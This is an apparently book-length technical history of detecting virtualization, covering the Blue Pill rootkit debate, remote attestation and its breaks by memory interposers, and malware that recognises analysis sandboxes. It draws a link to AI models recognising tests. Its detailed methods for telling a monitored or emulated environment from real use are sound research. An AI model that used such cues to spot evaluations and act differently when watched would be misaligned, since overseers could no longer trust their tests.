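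She also wanted the challengers to pay two people $200 an hour for six months, about $400,000 in total, to turn her prototype into a finished rootkit. Ptacek told eWEEK that his side had spent a month of spare time on its detector, and that her terms amounted to an admission that the detector could find Blue Pill. Rutkowska said this was his interpretation. The contest never took place, and both sides presented their arguments at Black Hat instead.

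The contest would have shown only whether one detector could find one version of one rootkit. Errata Security, a consulting firm, complained that the rules didn't address what Rutkowska had claimed. It suggested that the challengers first publish a detector and then let her try to evade it. It also suggested that other people install the detector on their own machines to check that it was reliable and didn't slow the machines down.

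The order of publication matters a great deal, because whichever side went second, Rutkowska with Blue Pill or the challengers with a detector, could have tailored its program to the other's. Settling whether a hypervisor can be undetectable in general would take an argument about all detectors, or at least about differences that no hypervisor can easily remove.

### Three kinds of discrepancy

Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues, several of whom worked on hypervisors at VMware and XenSource, had made an argument of the second kind in *Compatibility is Not Transparency* in May 2007. They argued that people were confusing two goals. A compatible virtual machine runs existing software correctly and fast, which is what customers pay for. A transparent one also hides its differences from real hardware, even from guest software that tests for them, and hardly any customer needs that.

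Garfinkel and colleagues sorted the differences into three groups.

**Logical discrepancies** are cases where virtual hardware looks or behaves unlike any real hardware. The value SIDT returns is one example. Another is the motherboard chipset. VMware always emulated the same Intel chipset from the 1990s, so a guest could find two AMD Opteron processors and 8 gigabytes of memory on an Intel board. No real computer could have this combination, but operating systems ran well on it because they mostly leave the chipset to the firmware.

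VMware could have emulated a modern chipset, but that would have taken a lot of work, and any mistake would have been another discrepancy. A hypervisor can also give the guest a real device, as Blue Pill did. But then other guests can't share the device, and because many devices write directly to memory, a guest that controls one might use it to overwrite the hypervisor. These drawbacks were acceptable for Blue Pill because it had only one guest and wasn't meant to isolate it.

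**Resource discrepancies** arise because the hypervisor uses part of the machine. Garfinkel and colleagues built a test based on the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones by looking them up in tables in memory. The TLB stores recent translations so that the processor can skip the lookup.

The test first reads from many pages of memory, which fills the TLB with their translations. It then changes the tables so that every page leads to different data, without telling the processor to discard the old translations. When the test reads the pages again, those whose translations are still in the TLB return the old data, and counting them gives an estimate of the TLB's size. The test then repeats the measurement with an instruction that always calls the hypervisor, if there is one. The hypervisor needs translations for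 its own memory, which push out some of the guest's, so the TLB seems smaller the second time.

The test doesn't use a clock. Keith Adams, a co-author, explained in *BluePill detection in two easy steps* (2007) that Intel's processors of the time emptied the TLB when they switched to the hypervisor. AMD's processors could keep the guest's translations, but the hypervisor still needed at least one TLB entry to find out why the guest had stopped. He reported that a prototype gave different results on bare metal, a software hypervisor and a hypervisor that used the new hardware support.

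Rutkowska and Tereshkin objected that Adams's version of the test didn't fill the whole TLB. AMD's TLB had 32 fast entries and 512 more in a second level, so Blue Pill could use entries that the test hadn't touched. The second level was divided into 128 groups of four, and each page could go into only one group, which they thought made it tricky to fill. Adams replied that any 512 neighbouring pages would fill it, because they fall into the 128 groups in turn, four to each. Rutkowska and Tereshkin had already accepted that an improved version of the test should work.

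**Timing discrepancies** include more than a general slowdown. Reading a register in a real device might take a hundred processor cycles. A virtual device's register is a value in the host's memory, so reading it might take only one cycle if the value is in the processor's cache, which is suspiciously fast. When the value is not in the cache, the read takes much longer, so the virtual device's read times also vary more than a real device's.

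Hypervisors are fast because their designers optimize for what guests usually do, but a guest can deliberately do something unusual. For example, some hypervisors keep modified copies of the guest's address tables. A guest that creates an enormous number of tables will overflow the space for these copies and suddenly run much more slowly. No ordinary program would do this, so the designers have little reason to fix the slowdown.

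### A race without a clock

A virtual clock can hide the time a trap takes, but Garfinkel and colleagues described a test that doesn't read a clock. The test requires a computer with two processors, or two cores on one chip.

One processor repeats and counts NOP, an instruction that does nothing and never traps. The other repeats CPUID, the identification instruction, which traps to the hypervisor every time if one is present. The program compares the two counts. In a hypothetical case, it counts 100 NOPs for each CPUID on bare metal and 2,000 under a hypervisor. Stopping the virtual clock during a trap doesn't hide the delay, because the first processor keeps counting.

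To hide the difference, the host would have to slow down the NOPs too, but it cannot intervene because they run directly on the hardware. An emulator could do this because it executes both instruction streams and can advance them in any proportion. A hypervisor could try to stop the other processor during every trap, but stopping and restarting a processor also takes time.

Edgar Barbosa presented a similar test for detecting Blue Pill in July 2007. Rutkowska and Tereshkin wrote that they had no good idea how to defeat it without something close to translating the guest's code. That would have meant giving up the main advantage of hardware support.

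The test doesn't need two processors. According to Garfinkel and colleagues, anything that happens at the same time as the program, such as a device copying data into memory, can take the place of the second processor.

### What a complete imitation costs

A host could in principle remove all these discrepancies by simulating the whole computer cycle by cycle, including its caches, its TLB and the delays of every device. Garfinkel and colleagues estimated that commercial emulators that reproduced a computer's logical behaviour but not its exact timing ran about 10 times slower than real hardware, and that cycle-accurate simulators ran about 25,000 times slower.

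At that rate, one second in the guest takes 25,000 seconds outside, or about 6.9 hours, and a day takes about 68 years. In a closed setting, a virtual clock would hide the slowdown from the guest, and every internal race would have the same result as on bare metal.

A single message from outside can reveal the host to the guest. Suppose the guest starts at noon on 1 July with the correct time and runs for one minute by its own clock, but outside it is now the evening of 18 July. The first email to arrive carries that date. The host could change the date, but if the email is digitally signed, the guest could detect the change. The host could also alter the guest's memory to defeat the signature check, but Garfinkel and colleagues deliberately excluded hosts that tamper with a guest to disable its tests.

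The message doesn't need to contain a date. If a server sends one packet every second, the guest will receive 25,000 per second by its own clock. Garfinkel and colleagues pointed out that a guest can use almost any outside communication as a clock, including small variations in the gaps between packets. The host could hold packets back and release them at a plausible rate, but it would fall steadily further behind the outside world, and any program that required a prompt answer would detect the delay.

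The time a host spends hiding from tests inside the computer therefore makes the host easier to detect from outside. Adams made the same objection to simulating the caches in software to defeat the TLB test, because the simulation would only widen the timing gaps.

Garfinkel and colleagues concluded that transparency is "fundamentally infeasible". They made a strong case for this when the guest has a network connection or must run at a useful speed. When the guest has no network connection and can run slowly, they showed only that transparency would take a great deal of resources.

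### Leaving before the test finishes

Rutkowska and Tereshkin accepted that Blue Pill couldn't intercept every outside clock, because a time server's replies might be encrypted. They proposed that it temporarily remove itself instead, a technique they called Blue Chicken.

Clocks outside the machine are coarse; a network time server has a resolution of about 10 milliseconds, by one estimate. Blue Pill adds 2,000 ticks to each read of the control register, or about a millionth of a second on a 2 GHz processor. A test would therefore need roughly 10,000 reads to accumulate a 10-millisecond delay, which no ordinary program makes. If Blue Pill detected too many reads in a short time, it would uninstall itself, let the rest of the test run on bare metal, and return after a few tens of milliseconds. It could do the same if a guest changed hundreds of address-table entries at once, as the TLB test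 does.

Adams replied that recognising every possible detector is as hard as the halting problem, which is true by the reasoning behind Rice's theorem. But Blue Pill doesn't need a perfect method, because it can give up control whenever it detects anything suspicious, and after a false alarm it loses control for only a few moments. It does have to recognise a test before the test produces a result, and Rutkowska and Tereshkin said they couldn't use the trick against Barbosa's race.

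A defender can also take advantage of Blue Pill's absences. Repeating the suspicious behaviour would keep it away, although they estimated that keeping it inactive half the time would use about half the processor's time. The defender could instead load a protective hypervisor while Blue Pill is away, to take its place before it returns. In their slides, Rutkowska and Tereshkin objected that the defender couldn't be sure Blue Pill had gone, and that a permanent protective hypervisor would block legitimate products such as Virtual PC. After reading the slides, Adams still recommended the idea. He wrote that a clean test meant either that there was no hypervisor or that Blue Pill had left temporarily, and that the defender should load a protective hypervisor in both cases.

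By this stage, nobody was defending the claim that a guest could not detect a hypervisor. If a hypervisor has to remove itself when a guest runs certain instructions, the guest could detect it if it stayed in place.

### A hypervisor is not evidence of an attack

Rutkowska and Tereshkin's most lasting objection was that all these tests detect any hypervisor, malicious or not. They expected virtualization to be everywhere soon, and called it "very naive" to conclude that someone had compromised a computer because it was running a hypervisor. In 3DTested's later *Exclusive Interview*, Rutkowska compared this to deciding that any program that makes network connections must be part of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

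The objection has less force on a PC whose owner knows that it shouldn't have a hypervisor, because any hypervisor found there is suspicious. But if the owner installed one on purpose, a positive test is expected and doesn't reveal whether there is a second hypervisor underneath. Rutkowska and Tereshkin had rewritten Blue Pill so that it could run other hypervisors as guests, and people in their training class ran more than 20 copies of it inside one another. Blue Pill couldn't yet run every hypervisor, however. Virtual PC crashed under it within a few milliseconds after Virtual PC's own guest switched to the processor's protected mode.

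Garfinkel and colleagues also forecast that virtual machines would become common, but were more optimistic. They argued that malware designed not to run on virtual machines would soon miss a large share of its commercial, military and institutional targets, so researchers who used virtual machines to study malware needn't worry much about being detected.

They were right about the spread of virtual machines. Companies that use cloud computing now routinely rent them. Windows 11 also turns on Microsoft's hypervisor by default on many new PCs, to keep some security functions separate from the rest of the operating system, so a program that detects a hypervisor today may well be running on someone's everyday laptop.

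This weakens another of their arguments. They had asked why anyone would put a rootkit in a hypervisor, since detecting a hypervisor is easier than finding out whether someone has tampered with the operating system. The argument holds only while legitimate hypervisors are rare. Suppose that one PC in 1,000 has a malicious hypervisor. If none of the others has a hypervisor, a perfect hypervisor detector raises one alarm, on the infected PC. If 500 of the others have legitimate hypervisors, it raises 501 alarms, and 500 of them are false.

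Their suggestion for prevention is a small hypervisor that loads before anything else and blocks any unsigned hypervisor from loading after it. It doesn't need to detect a hypervisor that is already running, but the owner has to be sure that it loaded first.

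## Proving to an outsider that hardware is real, 2003–2025

The detectors aimed at Blue Pill all ran on the computers they were testing, where a host may control the clock and can alter the result. An outsider at another computer has a separate clock and can decide independently what counts as a pass. Attestation is the evidence a computer gives the outsider about its hardware and software.

### A checksum with a deadline

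Suppose Alice runs a file server, and Mallory wants to connect several hundred computers borrowed from a distant colleague. If one of them is an emulator, whoever controls it can read or change everything on it, and Alice can't visit them all. Kennell and Jamieson (2003), in *Establishing the Genuinity of Remote Computer Systems*, used this example to introduce a test that needs no special hardware:

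1. The outsider sends a checksum program and a layout for the computer's memory, and starts a clock.
2. The computer runs the program over the core of its own operating system. The program adds up data from pseudorandom places, and keeps mixing in the number of times the processor has failed to find an address in its TLB, the store of recent address translations.
3. The computer encrypts the result and sends it back.
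4. The outsider accepts the computer if the result is correct and arrived before the deadline.

Altered software gives a different sum. An emulator can get the right sum, but it has to work out the TLB's contents at every step, while a real processor maintains them automatically. The outsider gets the correct sum in advance from a slow simulator or from a computer that has already passed the test.

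Kennell and Jamieson acknowledged that distinguishing a real processor from a simulator seems to contradict Turing. The deadline resolves this, because universality guarantees that an emulator can produce the right answer, but not that it can do so in time.

Kennell and Jamieson tried the test on a 133 MHz Pentium, which answered in 7.93 seconds. Bochs, an ordinary PC emulator, took 18.53 seconds on a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4, even though it skipped the instructions that read the counters and so couldn't have got the right answer. They then wrote the fastest simulator they could, by hand and with full knowledge of the test. It took 10.72 seconds on the same Pentium 4, and they used that time as the deadline.

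A forger with a faster host can beat this deadline. If the handwritten simulator speeds up in proportion to the clock, it takes 10.72 × 2.4/3, or about 8.6 seconds, on a 3 GHz host. Making the test longer doesn't help, because the forger's time and the deadline grow together.

The real Pentium has 2.79 seconds to spare, so a network delay of 3 seconds makes it fail. If the outsider adds 3 seconds to the deadline, a forger with a fast connection can use them for simulation, and even the 2.4 GHz host passes easily. A longer test does help with network delays, because doubling its length doubles the spare time but not the delay.

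Kennell and Jamieson chose an old processor to make the test difficult. A forger imitating the newest chip can't get a host many times faster than that chip. But hosts keep getting faster, so every processor eventually becomes too old for the test.

### Altered software on a real processor

Shankar, Chew and Tygar (2004), in *Side effects are not sufficient to authenticate software*, attacked the test by running slightly altered software on a real processor, without emulating any hardware. Most of the TLB and cache behaviour therefore stayed correct automatically.

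The checksum program filled about half of a 4-kilobyte page of memory, so the attackers put their own code in the empty half. Whenever the checksum was about to read a byte of that code, the altered program used the 0 that should have been there. To recognise those reads, it needed a table showing which of 4,096 virtual pages mapped to the altered page. Reading the table from memory would have disturbed the cache, so the attackers wrote it into the program's instructions.

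The altered program took 6.38 seconds, against 4.71 for the original. This 35 per cent slowdown equals the margin that Kennell and Jamieson's deadline allows. The match is not conclusive, because Kennell and Jamieson had declined to share their code and Shankar and colleagues had to reconstruct it from the published description. The reconstruction also ran on a different processor and lacked the unusual memory layout.

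But the attacker can easily gain more time by claiming to have a 2 GHz chip and using a 3 GHz chip from the same family, because the checksum doesn't measure clock speed.

The attacker can also pass the challenge to another computer. Shankar and colleagues imagined a company that charges players of an online game $2 a month to help them cheat. Each player's modified console forwards the challenge to the company, which runs it on suitable hardware and returns the answer. The outsider correctly concludes that a real console did the calculation, but the player is using a different one.

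### Pioneer

*Pioneer*, a 2005 paper by Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, made the timing much tighter by assuming more. The outsider had to know the processor's exact model and speed, and the computer could communicate only with the outsider during the test, for example over a direct cable, so it could not forward the challenge.

Their checksum was a short loop they had tried to make as fast as possible, so that any extra work would noticeably slow it. The fastest forgery they found added 0.6 processor cycles to each pass through the loop. A forger might save up to 0.2516 milliseconds overall with a faster connection and a prepared cache, which is about 704,000 cycles on their 2.8 GHz processor. The added time outweighs that saving only after about 1.2 million passes (704,000 ÷ 0.6), so they used 2.5 million.

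The test took about 49 milliseconds, and the forgery added about half a millisecond. In trials at two places on a local network, the outsider caught every forgery. At one place, it also rejected 5 of 60 honest answers because of network delays. A processor running 2 per cent faster than declared would have saved about a millisecond and hidden the forgery, so Seshadri and colleagues also had to assume that nobody had changed or overclocked the processor.

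Pioneer's designers expected hypervisors to fail its timing test because each pass of the test's loop reads the processor's flags, which record whether interrupts are off. Hypervisors of the time kept a separate copy of this setting for the guest, so they would have to correct each read, which would take time. In *Pioneer and Virtualization* (2005), a VMware developer objected that hypervisors can make some instructions faster. Turning on interrupts can take more than 100 cycles on real hardware, but a loop that did so took about 9 cycles per pass in a VMware guest.

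A reader replied that Pioneer changes the interrupt setting only once but reads the flags on every pass, and that a hypervisor's substitute for the read must do everything the real instruction does and more. The developer agreed, and also agreed that the coming hardware support for virtualization would make an attack more plausible, because the guest could read its own flags without the hypervisor intervening.

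Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi describe a later design in *Conqueror*. They list hypervisors as an attack that Pioneer doesn't take into account, and note that other researchers had defeated Pioneer by exploiting the processor's separate TLBs for instructions and data. An attacker can make the two TLBs disagree, so that the processor runs altered code at an address but the checksum reads the original code there. Kennell also moved away from timing alone, and in *A practical method for authentication of remote computer systems* (2008) used the software test's deficiencies to motivate a hardware version.

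### A key inside the chip

In a mailing-list discussion of how to verify that a remote computer is "the real thing," someone had answered, "You cannot." Smith (2003), in *fyi*, replied that "there are no absolutes" but that a secure coprocessor makes an attack much harder. A secure coprocessor is a small computer that holds secret keys in a tamper-resistant case and proves its identity rather than its speed.

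The proof is a digital signature, which involves two related numbers. The private key produces signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip found in most modern PCs, uses signatures for attestation as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives the TPM a private key that never leaves the chip, and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the PC starts, each program calculates a hash, or short fingerprint, of the next program before running it, and sends the hash to the TPM. The TPM combines the hash with the current value of a register and stores a hash of the two. Later software can add to this record but can't undo earlier entries.
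3. The outsider sends a random number.
4. The TPM signs the random number together with the register's value.
5. The outsider checks the certificate and the signature, and compares the register with the value that approved software would produce.

(In practice, the TPM signs with a second key, which is authenticated using the first.) The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old signature. The outsider learns what software the PC loaded, but Seshadri and colleagues pointed out that an attacker may have compromised it since.

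The TPM also can't check the hashes it receives. Someone who wired a real TPM to a different computer could send it the hashes of approved software, and it would sign them.

Newer systems avoid this by measuring and signing inside the main processor's package. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine from the hypervisor that runs it. The processor encrypts the protected memory, so a cloud company can rent out a server without being able to read the customer's data.

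The processor hashes the protected software while loading it. The software then makes a new pair of keys and requests a report from the chip, supplying the outsider's random number and a hash of the new public key. The chip signs a report containing this data, the hash of the software and the versions of the chip's security code. The outsider checks the report against Intel's or AMD's certificates, then uses the new public key to encrypt whatever the software needs, such as the password to a database.

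A valid report is meant to show that a real processor limits what a hypervisor can read or change. It doesn't mean the software is on bare metal, since a guest protected by TDX or SEV-SNP always has a hypervisor underneath it.

### Why universality doesn't help a forger

A universal machine can imitate another machine only if it is given a description of that machine, including the contents of its memory. Intel and AMD publish how their processors behave but not the private keys inside them. An emulator can therefore run a chip's signing routine perfectly, but it would need the chip's key to produce equally valid signatures.

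A forger could in principle calculate the private key from the public key, which determines it. Chips commonly sign with 256-bit elliptic-curve keys, for which the best known method on an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion steps a second. As with the timed checksum, the obstacle is time, but here a host ten times faster makes no practical difference. Network delays don't matter either, because a signature is just as convincing an hour later.

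All this depends on the key remaining secret. Anyone who extracts it can sign reports about software running in an emulator, and the outsider can't tell those reports from real ones.

### Reading memory from outside the processor

In 2025, researchers extracted such keys with cheap equipment. They placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and the motherboard, where data passes to and from the processor.

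The data is encrypted at that point, but Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains that SGX's encryption is deterministic. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value, so an observer can recognise repeated values without breaking the cipher. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue used this in an attack called WireTap to recover the key that signs SGX's reports. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the equipment costs less than $1,000 second-hand.

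A team led from KU Leuven in Belgium built a device for less than 50 euros that tampers with memory traffic instead of only recording it. Their attack, Battering RAM, worked against both SGX and SEV-SNP. Team member Jo Van Bulck said in the university's announcement that an attacker needs only limited physical access to the motherboard.

WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4 memory. In October, the WireTap team announced TEE.fail, which works on the newer DDR5 and against both TDX and SEV-SNP. The team said it had extracted attestation keys "from fully updated machines in trusted status" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

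The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel cited a 2021 paper in which it had described the limits of its memory encryption, and did not plan to list the DDR4 attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws. It recommended a stronger encryption mode on recent processors, which helps against Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on DDR5. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

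Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is what these systems are supposed to protect against. The manufacturers are right about what their technical documents promised, but Schneier's objection is stronger from a customer's point of view, because the cloud company the customer wants protection from keeps the servers in its own buildings.

Intel also advised outsiders to find out how well a computer's owner protects it physically, and suggested that owners use their certificates to show which machines are theirs. The advice is sensible, but it brings back much of the trust in the owner that attestation was meant to replace. A valid signature is good evidence of a real processor if the outsider also has reason to believe nobody with an interposer has been near it.

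### Tests that require a quantum computer

Another approach is to ask the hardware to do something an emulator can't do in time, even if the emulator's owner has stolen every key. Quantum computers make this possible, but only for proving that a machine is a quantum computer.

An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, but describing the state of *n* quantum bits, or qubits, generally takes 2^*n* numbers. For 56 qubits that is about 7 × 10^16 numbers, which would fill more than a billion gigabytes. Some methods avoid storing all the numbers at once, but no known method is fast for every circuit.

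Brakerski, Christiano and colleagues (2018), in *A Cryptographic Test of Quantumness and Certifiable Randomness from a Single Quantum Device*, proposed a test based on a function *f* that gives every output for exactly two inputs. Anyone can compute *f*, but finding two inputs with the same output is very hard without a secret that only the outsider has. In simplified form, each round goes as follows:

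1. The quantum computer applies *f* to a combination of all possible inputs, measures the output and sends it to the outsider. The computer is left with a combination of just the two inputs, *x*₀ and *x*₁, that give this output.
2. The outsider tosses a coin. For heads, the computer must return either *x*₀ or *x*₁. For tails, it must return a list of bit positions, not empty, that includes an even number of the places where *x*₀ and *x*₁ differ.
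3. The outsider uses the secret to find both inputs and checks the answer.

A quantum computer can answer either question but not both, because the measurement that answers one destroys the state needed for the other. An ordinary program can choose an input *x* and send *f*(*x*). It will then always be right on heads, but on tails it can only guess and will be right half the time. It passes 75 per cent of rounds on average, so its chance of passing 100 in a row is about one in three trillion.

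An ordinary program can't do much better, because if it could reliably answer whichever question it was asked, someone could get both answers from it. They could run it in a virtual machine, save a snapshot after it sends the output, ask for heads, then restore the snapshot and ask for tails. Brakerski and colleagues proved that having both answers would solve a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard even for quantum computers. The snapshot method doesn't work on a quantum computer, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof also applies to emulators, since anyone running one can save and restore its state like that of any other program.

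A convincing version needs better quantum hardware than was available in 2025. That year, Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues used a timed test that existing machines could pass, described in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*. They sent randomly chosen circuits over the internet to a Quantinuum computer whose qubits are 56 charged atoms held in place. For each circuit, the computer had to return a 56-bit string within a few seconds.

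Each circuit makes some strings more likely than others. An emulator that hasn't finished simulating the circuit can't identify the likelier ones, so the strings it returns score badly on average. The team later used several supercomputers to check a sample of the answers. They concluded that the answers contained at least 71,313 bits of genuine randomness, which could be used, for example, to run a fair lottery.

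This conclusion assumes that a cheat has limited computing power and a restricted set of methods. A much faster supercomputer or a better way to simulate the circuits would invalidate it, just as a faster host defeats the timed checksum. The outsider also has to run the slow simulation to check the answers. In this experiment, that simulation ran at a combined speed of about 10^18 operations per second. The 2018 test doesn't need this simulation because the outsider has the secret.

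Neither test identifies which quantum computer answered, so a cheat could forward the challenge to someone else's. The tests also can't help Alice with her borrowed PCs, which aren't quantum computers.

### Why the guest can't use the same proof

Alice uses her own computer to check a signature. If the check fails, she can refuse to connect the borrowed machine to her file server, whatever the software on that machine reports. Her conclusion depends on her own computer and clock working properly, which the owner of the borrowed machine doesn't control.

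A guest on the borrowed machine could ask for the same signed report and run the same check, but if the processor is emulated, the host carries out the calculations that verify the signature. The host could replace Intel's public key in the guest's memory with its own, or change the result from "invalid" to "valid". The guest would then continue as if it were on real hardware.

The guest can't solve the problem by asking Alice for her verdict, because her reply arrives through the host. She can sign the reply, but the guest has to check the signature on the same processor.

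Alice can still make the program harder to run in an emulator by encrypting most of it and releasing the key only after a successful attestation. If the attestation keys are safe, the program should then decrypt only on a real chip. But the decrypted program can't establish from this that it is running on one, because anyone who obtained a decrypted copy could run it in an emulator, with the same record in its memory of having passed Alice's check.

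## Malware that checks for the analyst's emulator, 2006–2026

A guest can often find evidence that its hardware is virtual and change its behaviour, though it can't prove that its hardware is real. Malware authors have a reason to look for such evidence, because security companies run suspicious programs in virtual machines to see what they do. Malware analysis was the first large trial of emulation as a way of testing software, long before AI models began to recognise when they were being tested.

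### What an analysis sandbox does

Antivirus companies receive far more suspicious files than their staff can examine, and malware authors often disguise their code so that reading it reveals little. An analysis sandbox runs the file instead, usually in four steps:

1. The sandbox restores a virtual PC from a saved snapshot, so nothing is left over from the previous file.
2. A small helper program starts the suspicious file.
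3. For a few minutes, the sandbox records what the program does, such as the files it creates, the settings it changes and the servers it contacts.
4. The sandbox produces a report and discards the used PC.

The report covers only what the program did during those minutes. If the program detects a virtual machine and exits, the report shows only that it started and stopped, as a harmless program might. Running the file again gives the same result, because the snapshot restores the same evidence. The company may then mark the file as safe.

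Malware can act on quite weak evidence that it is in a sandbox, because its author loses only one victim if it is wrong. If it fails to detect a sandbox, it may reveal its behaviour to a company that then protects all its customers.

### Faults that an emulator doesn't copy

By 2007, many analysts believed that emulators were harder to detect than hypervisors. Red Pill, for instance, doesn't work on an emulator that carries out every instruction in software. In *Detecting System Emulators*, Raffetseder, Kruegel and Kirda tested this belief on QEMU, the emulator used by the analysis tool TTAnalyze.

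Some of the differences between QEMU and a real Pentium 4 were omissions. The Pentium 4 raises an error if a program writes to a certain reserved register or executes an instruction longer than 15 bytes. QEMU raised no error in either case, although its programmers could have fixed both omissions by following Intel's manual more closely.

Other tests used faults in the chip itself. Intel's list of known faults in the Pentium 4 had 104 entries, and Intel had no plan to fix 45 of them. Raffetseder and colleagues picked two that looked easy to reproduce. Both appeared on a real Pentium 4 but not in QEMU. Even an emulator that followed the manual perfectly would fail these tests. A real processor of a different model would fail them too, so a missing fault is evidence of emulation only if the machine identifies itself as a Pentium 4.

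Another test was to turn off the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The real computer became much slower, whereas QEMU and VMware ignored the instruction and ran as fast as before. The test also worked on two hypervisors that used Intel's then-new hardware support for virtualization. A hypervisor could turn off the cache, but that would slow down everything else on the computer.

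Some of these tests have to run in the guest's kernel, so only malware that has already taken over the operating system can use them. Even so, the study showed that emulators have logical and timing discrepancies like those Garfinkel and colleagues described in hypervisors. QEMU's programmers could remove each difference once they knew about it, but malware could still detect the emulator by any difference that remained.

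### Five requirements for a hidden observer

Dinaburg, Royal and colleagues (2008), in *Ether*, worked out what an analysis tool would need in order to be undetectable. They called a tool transparent if every program executes the same sequence of instructions with the tool as without it. They gave five requirements:

1. **Higher privilege.** The tool must have more control over the computer than the malware can ever gain. A monitoring program inside the guest's copy of Windows fails this requirement, because malware may take over the kernel.
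2. **No unprivileged side effects.** The tool will change some things, such as the contents of a register. Any instruction that could reveal a change must trap, so that the tool can supply the original value. Instructions that read a clock must trap too.
3. **Identical instructions.** An instruction that doesn't trap must have exactly the same effect as it would without the tool.
4. **Transparent exception handling.** After a trap, the tool must leave the guest in the state it would otherwise have reached and resume it at the right instruction.
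5. **Identical measurement of time.** Whenever the program measures time, it must get the result it would have got without the tool.

Popek and Goldberg's definition of a virtual machine allowed differences in timing, but the fifth requirement doesn't.

Dinaburg and colleagues built their tool, Ether, on the Xen hypervisor and used Intel's hardware support for virtualization. To trace a program, Ether sets a flag that makes the processor stop after each instruction. If the program tries to read the flag, Ether intercepts the attempt and returns the value the flag would have if the program were not being traced.

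Ether can also subtract its own delays from the clock the guest reads. This works when Ether adds extra steps to the computer's normal handling of an event, because it can time those steps. It is much harder when Ether's routine replaces the normal one, because the normal routine never runs and Ether can't measure how long it would have taken.

Dinaburg and colleagues argued that an emulator can't be guaranteed to execute instructions exactly as the real chip does, because no algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary Turing machines are equivalent. This overstates the result, which, like Rice's theorem, rules out a general method but not a proof that one particular emulator matches one particular specification. Their practical point is stronger, that a hypervisor runs most instructions on the real chip and so reproduces the chip's faults without extra work.

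Dinaburg and colleagues acknowledged that an open network connection breaks the fifth requirement, because Ether can't adjust a remote server's clock. Their proof also assumes that the program receives the same outside inputs with and without Ether, but a program slowed by Ether sends its requests later and may get different replies.

Disconnecting the computer from the network removes the outside clock, but it can also make the analysis useless. Most malware communicates with other computers to do its work, so it may do nothing worth recording without a connection.

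### One sample on four machines

Analysts can also avoid detection by running malware on a real PC. In 2011, Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel described BareBox, which could restore a physical Windows PC to a clean state within four seconds, without a restart. They ran 42 malware samples known to hide their malicious behavior in virtual or emulated systems, and all 42 showed it on the real PC.

Real PCs are harder to observe, because there is no host underneath to record what the program does, and the malware might detect a monitoring program on the PC itself. *BareCloud* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2014) got around this by running each sample at the same time on a real PC, in Ether, in a QEMU-based sandbox called Anubis, and in a VirtualBox hypervisor sandbox, then comparing its behavior across them. A sample that is active on the real PC but quiet elsewhere is probably evading analysis, even if nobody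 knows how it detected the virtual machines.

The helper program on the real PC deleted itself after starting the sample. BareCloud later compared the disk with its earlier contents and examined network traffic recorded outside the PC. It could therefore miss activity that left no lasting change on the disk and used no network.

A sample can also behave differently on two machines by chance. It might choose a random file name, need software that one machine lacks, or contact a server that answers only one of the machines. To limit these differences, Kirat and colleagues put the same basic software on all four systems and gave them the same answers to requests for internet addresses.

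BareCloud also compared behaviour at several levels of detail. If two runs each create one file under a different random name, they still match at a more general level, because both created a file. If one run uses the network and the other doesn't, they differ at the most general level, however many files they have in common. BareCloud combined these comparisons into a score between 0 (no difference) and 1, and counted a sample as evasive if the score was above a threshold.

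Kirat and colleagues chose the threshold using 111 evasive samples and 119 others, all of which they had analysed by hand. A threshold of 0.84 produced no false alarms but found only 40 per cent of the evasive samples. They then applied it to 110,005 samples from a four-month period starting in July 2013. BareCloud classified 5,835 of them, about 5.3 per cent, as evasive. Of these, 2,530 made lasting changes on the real PC but in none of the three virtual systems.

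The 5.3 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how common evasion was. Kirat and colleagues selected the samples partly by how they behaved in Anubis, and they had no independent way to confirm the 5,835 results. The strict threshold probably also missed many evasive samples. If it found 40 per cent of them, as in the smaller test, and produced no false positives, the true number was about 14,500.

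Ether recorded no lasting changes from 4,562 of the 5,835 malware samples. Many of these had detected the virtual machine's disk and other devices, which Xen borrowed from QEMU. Dinaburg and colleagues had designed Ether to hide itself, but not the virtual machine it monitored. Some other samples used ordinary timing tests to detect the delay that Ether's monitoring caused.

BareCloud's method requires the sample to act on at least one of the machines. If a sample waits for an hour, or until a person uses the computer, it will do nothing on all four and the comparison will find no difference. An emulator can sometimes shorten a plain wait by moving the guest's clock forward. But the sandbox can't easily skip a long calculation that the malware has to finish before it can decrypt its harmful part.

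### Signs of ordinary use

A sandbox normally returns to the same snapshot after every sample, so it never accumulates the clutter of a PC in everyday use. In *Spotless Sandboxes* (2017), Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues tested whether a program could recognise sandboxes by this lack of clutter, without examining the processor.

They wrote a program that counted such things as cookies and log entries. It ran on 270 people's own computers, mostly those of paid volunteers recruited online. They also submitted it to public malware-analysis services and collected 98 records from the sandboxes of 16 operators. For comparison, they ran it on 22 fresh installations of Windows. These are some of the averages:

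| | Users' computers | Sandboxes | Fresh installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different web addresses visited | 28,000 | 14 | 2 |
| Cookies | 3,000 | 135 | 2 |
| Files downloaded in a browser | 340 | 3 | 0 |
| Stored internet address lookups | 151 | 4 | 3 |

Miramirkhani and colleagues then trained a set of decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a count is above some number. They penalized mistaking a sandbox for a user's computer ten times as heavily as the opposite mistake, to reflect a malware author's priorities.

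The decision trees correctly classified 92.86 per cent of the 49 sandbox records and 49 users' computers left out of their training. They mistook 2 sandboxes for users' computers and 5 users' computers for sandboxes.

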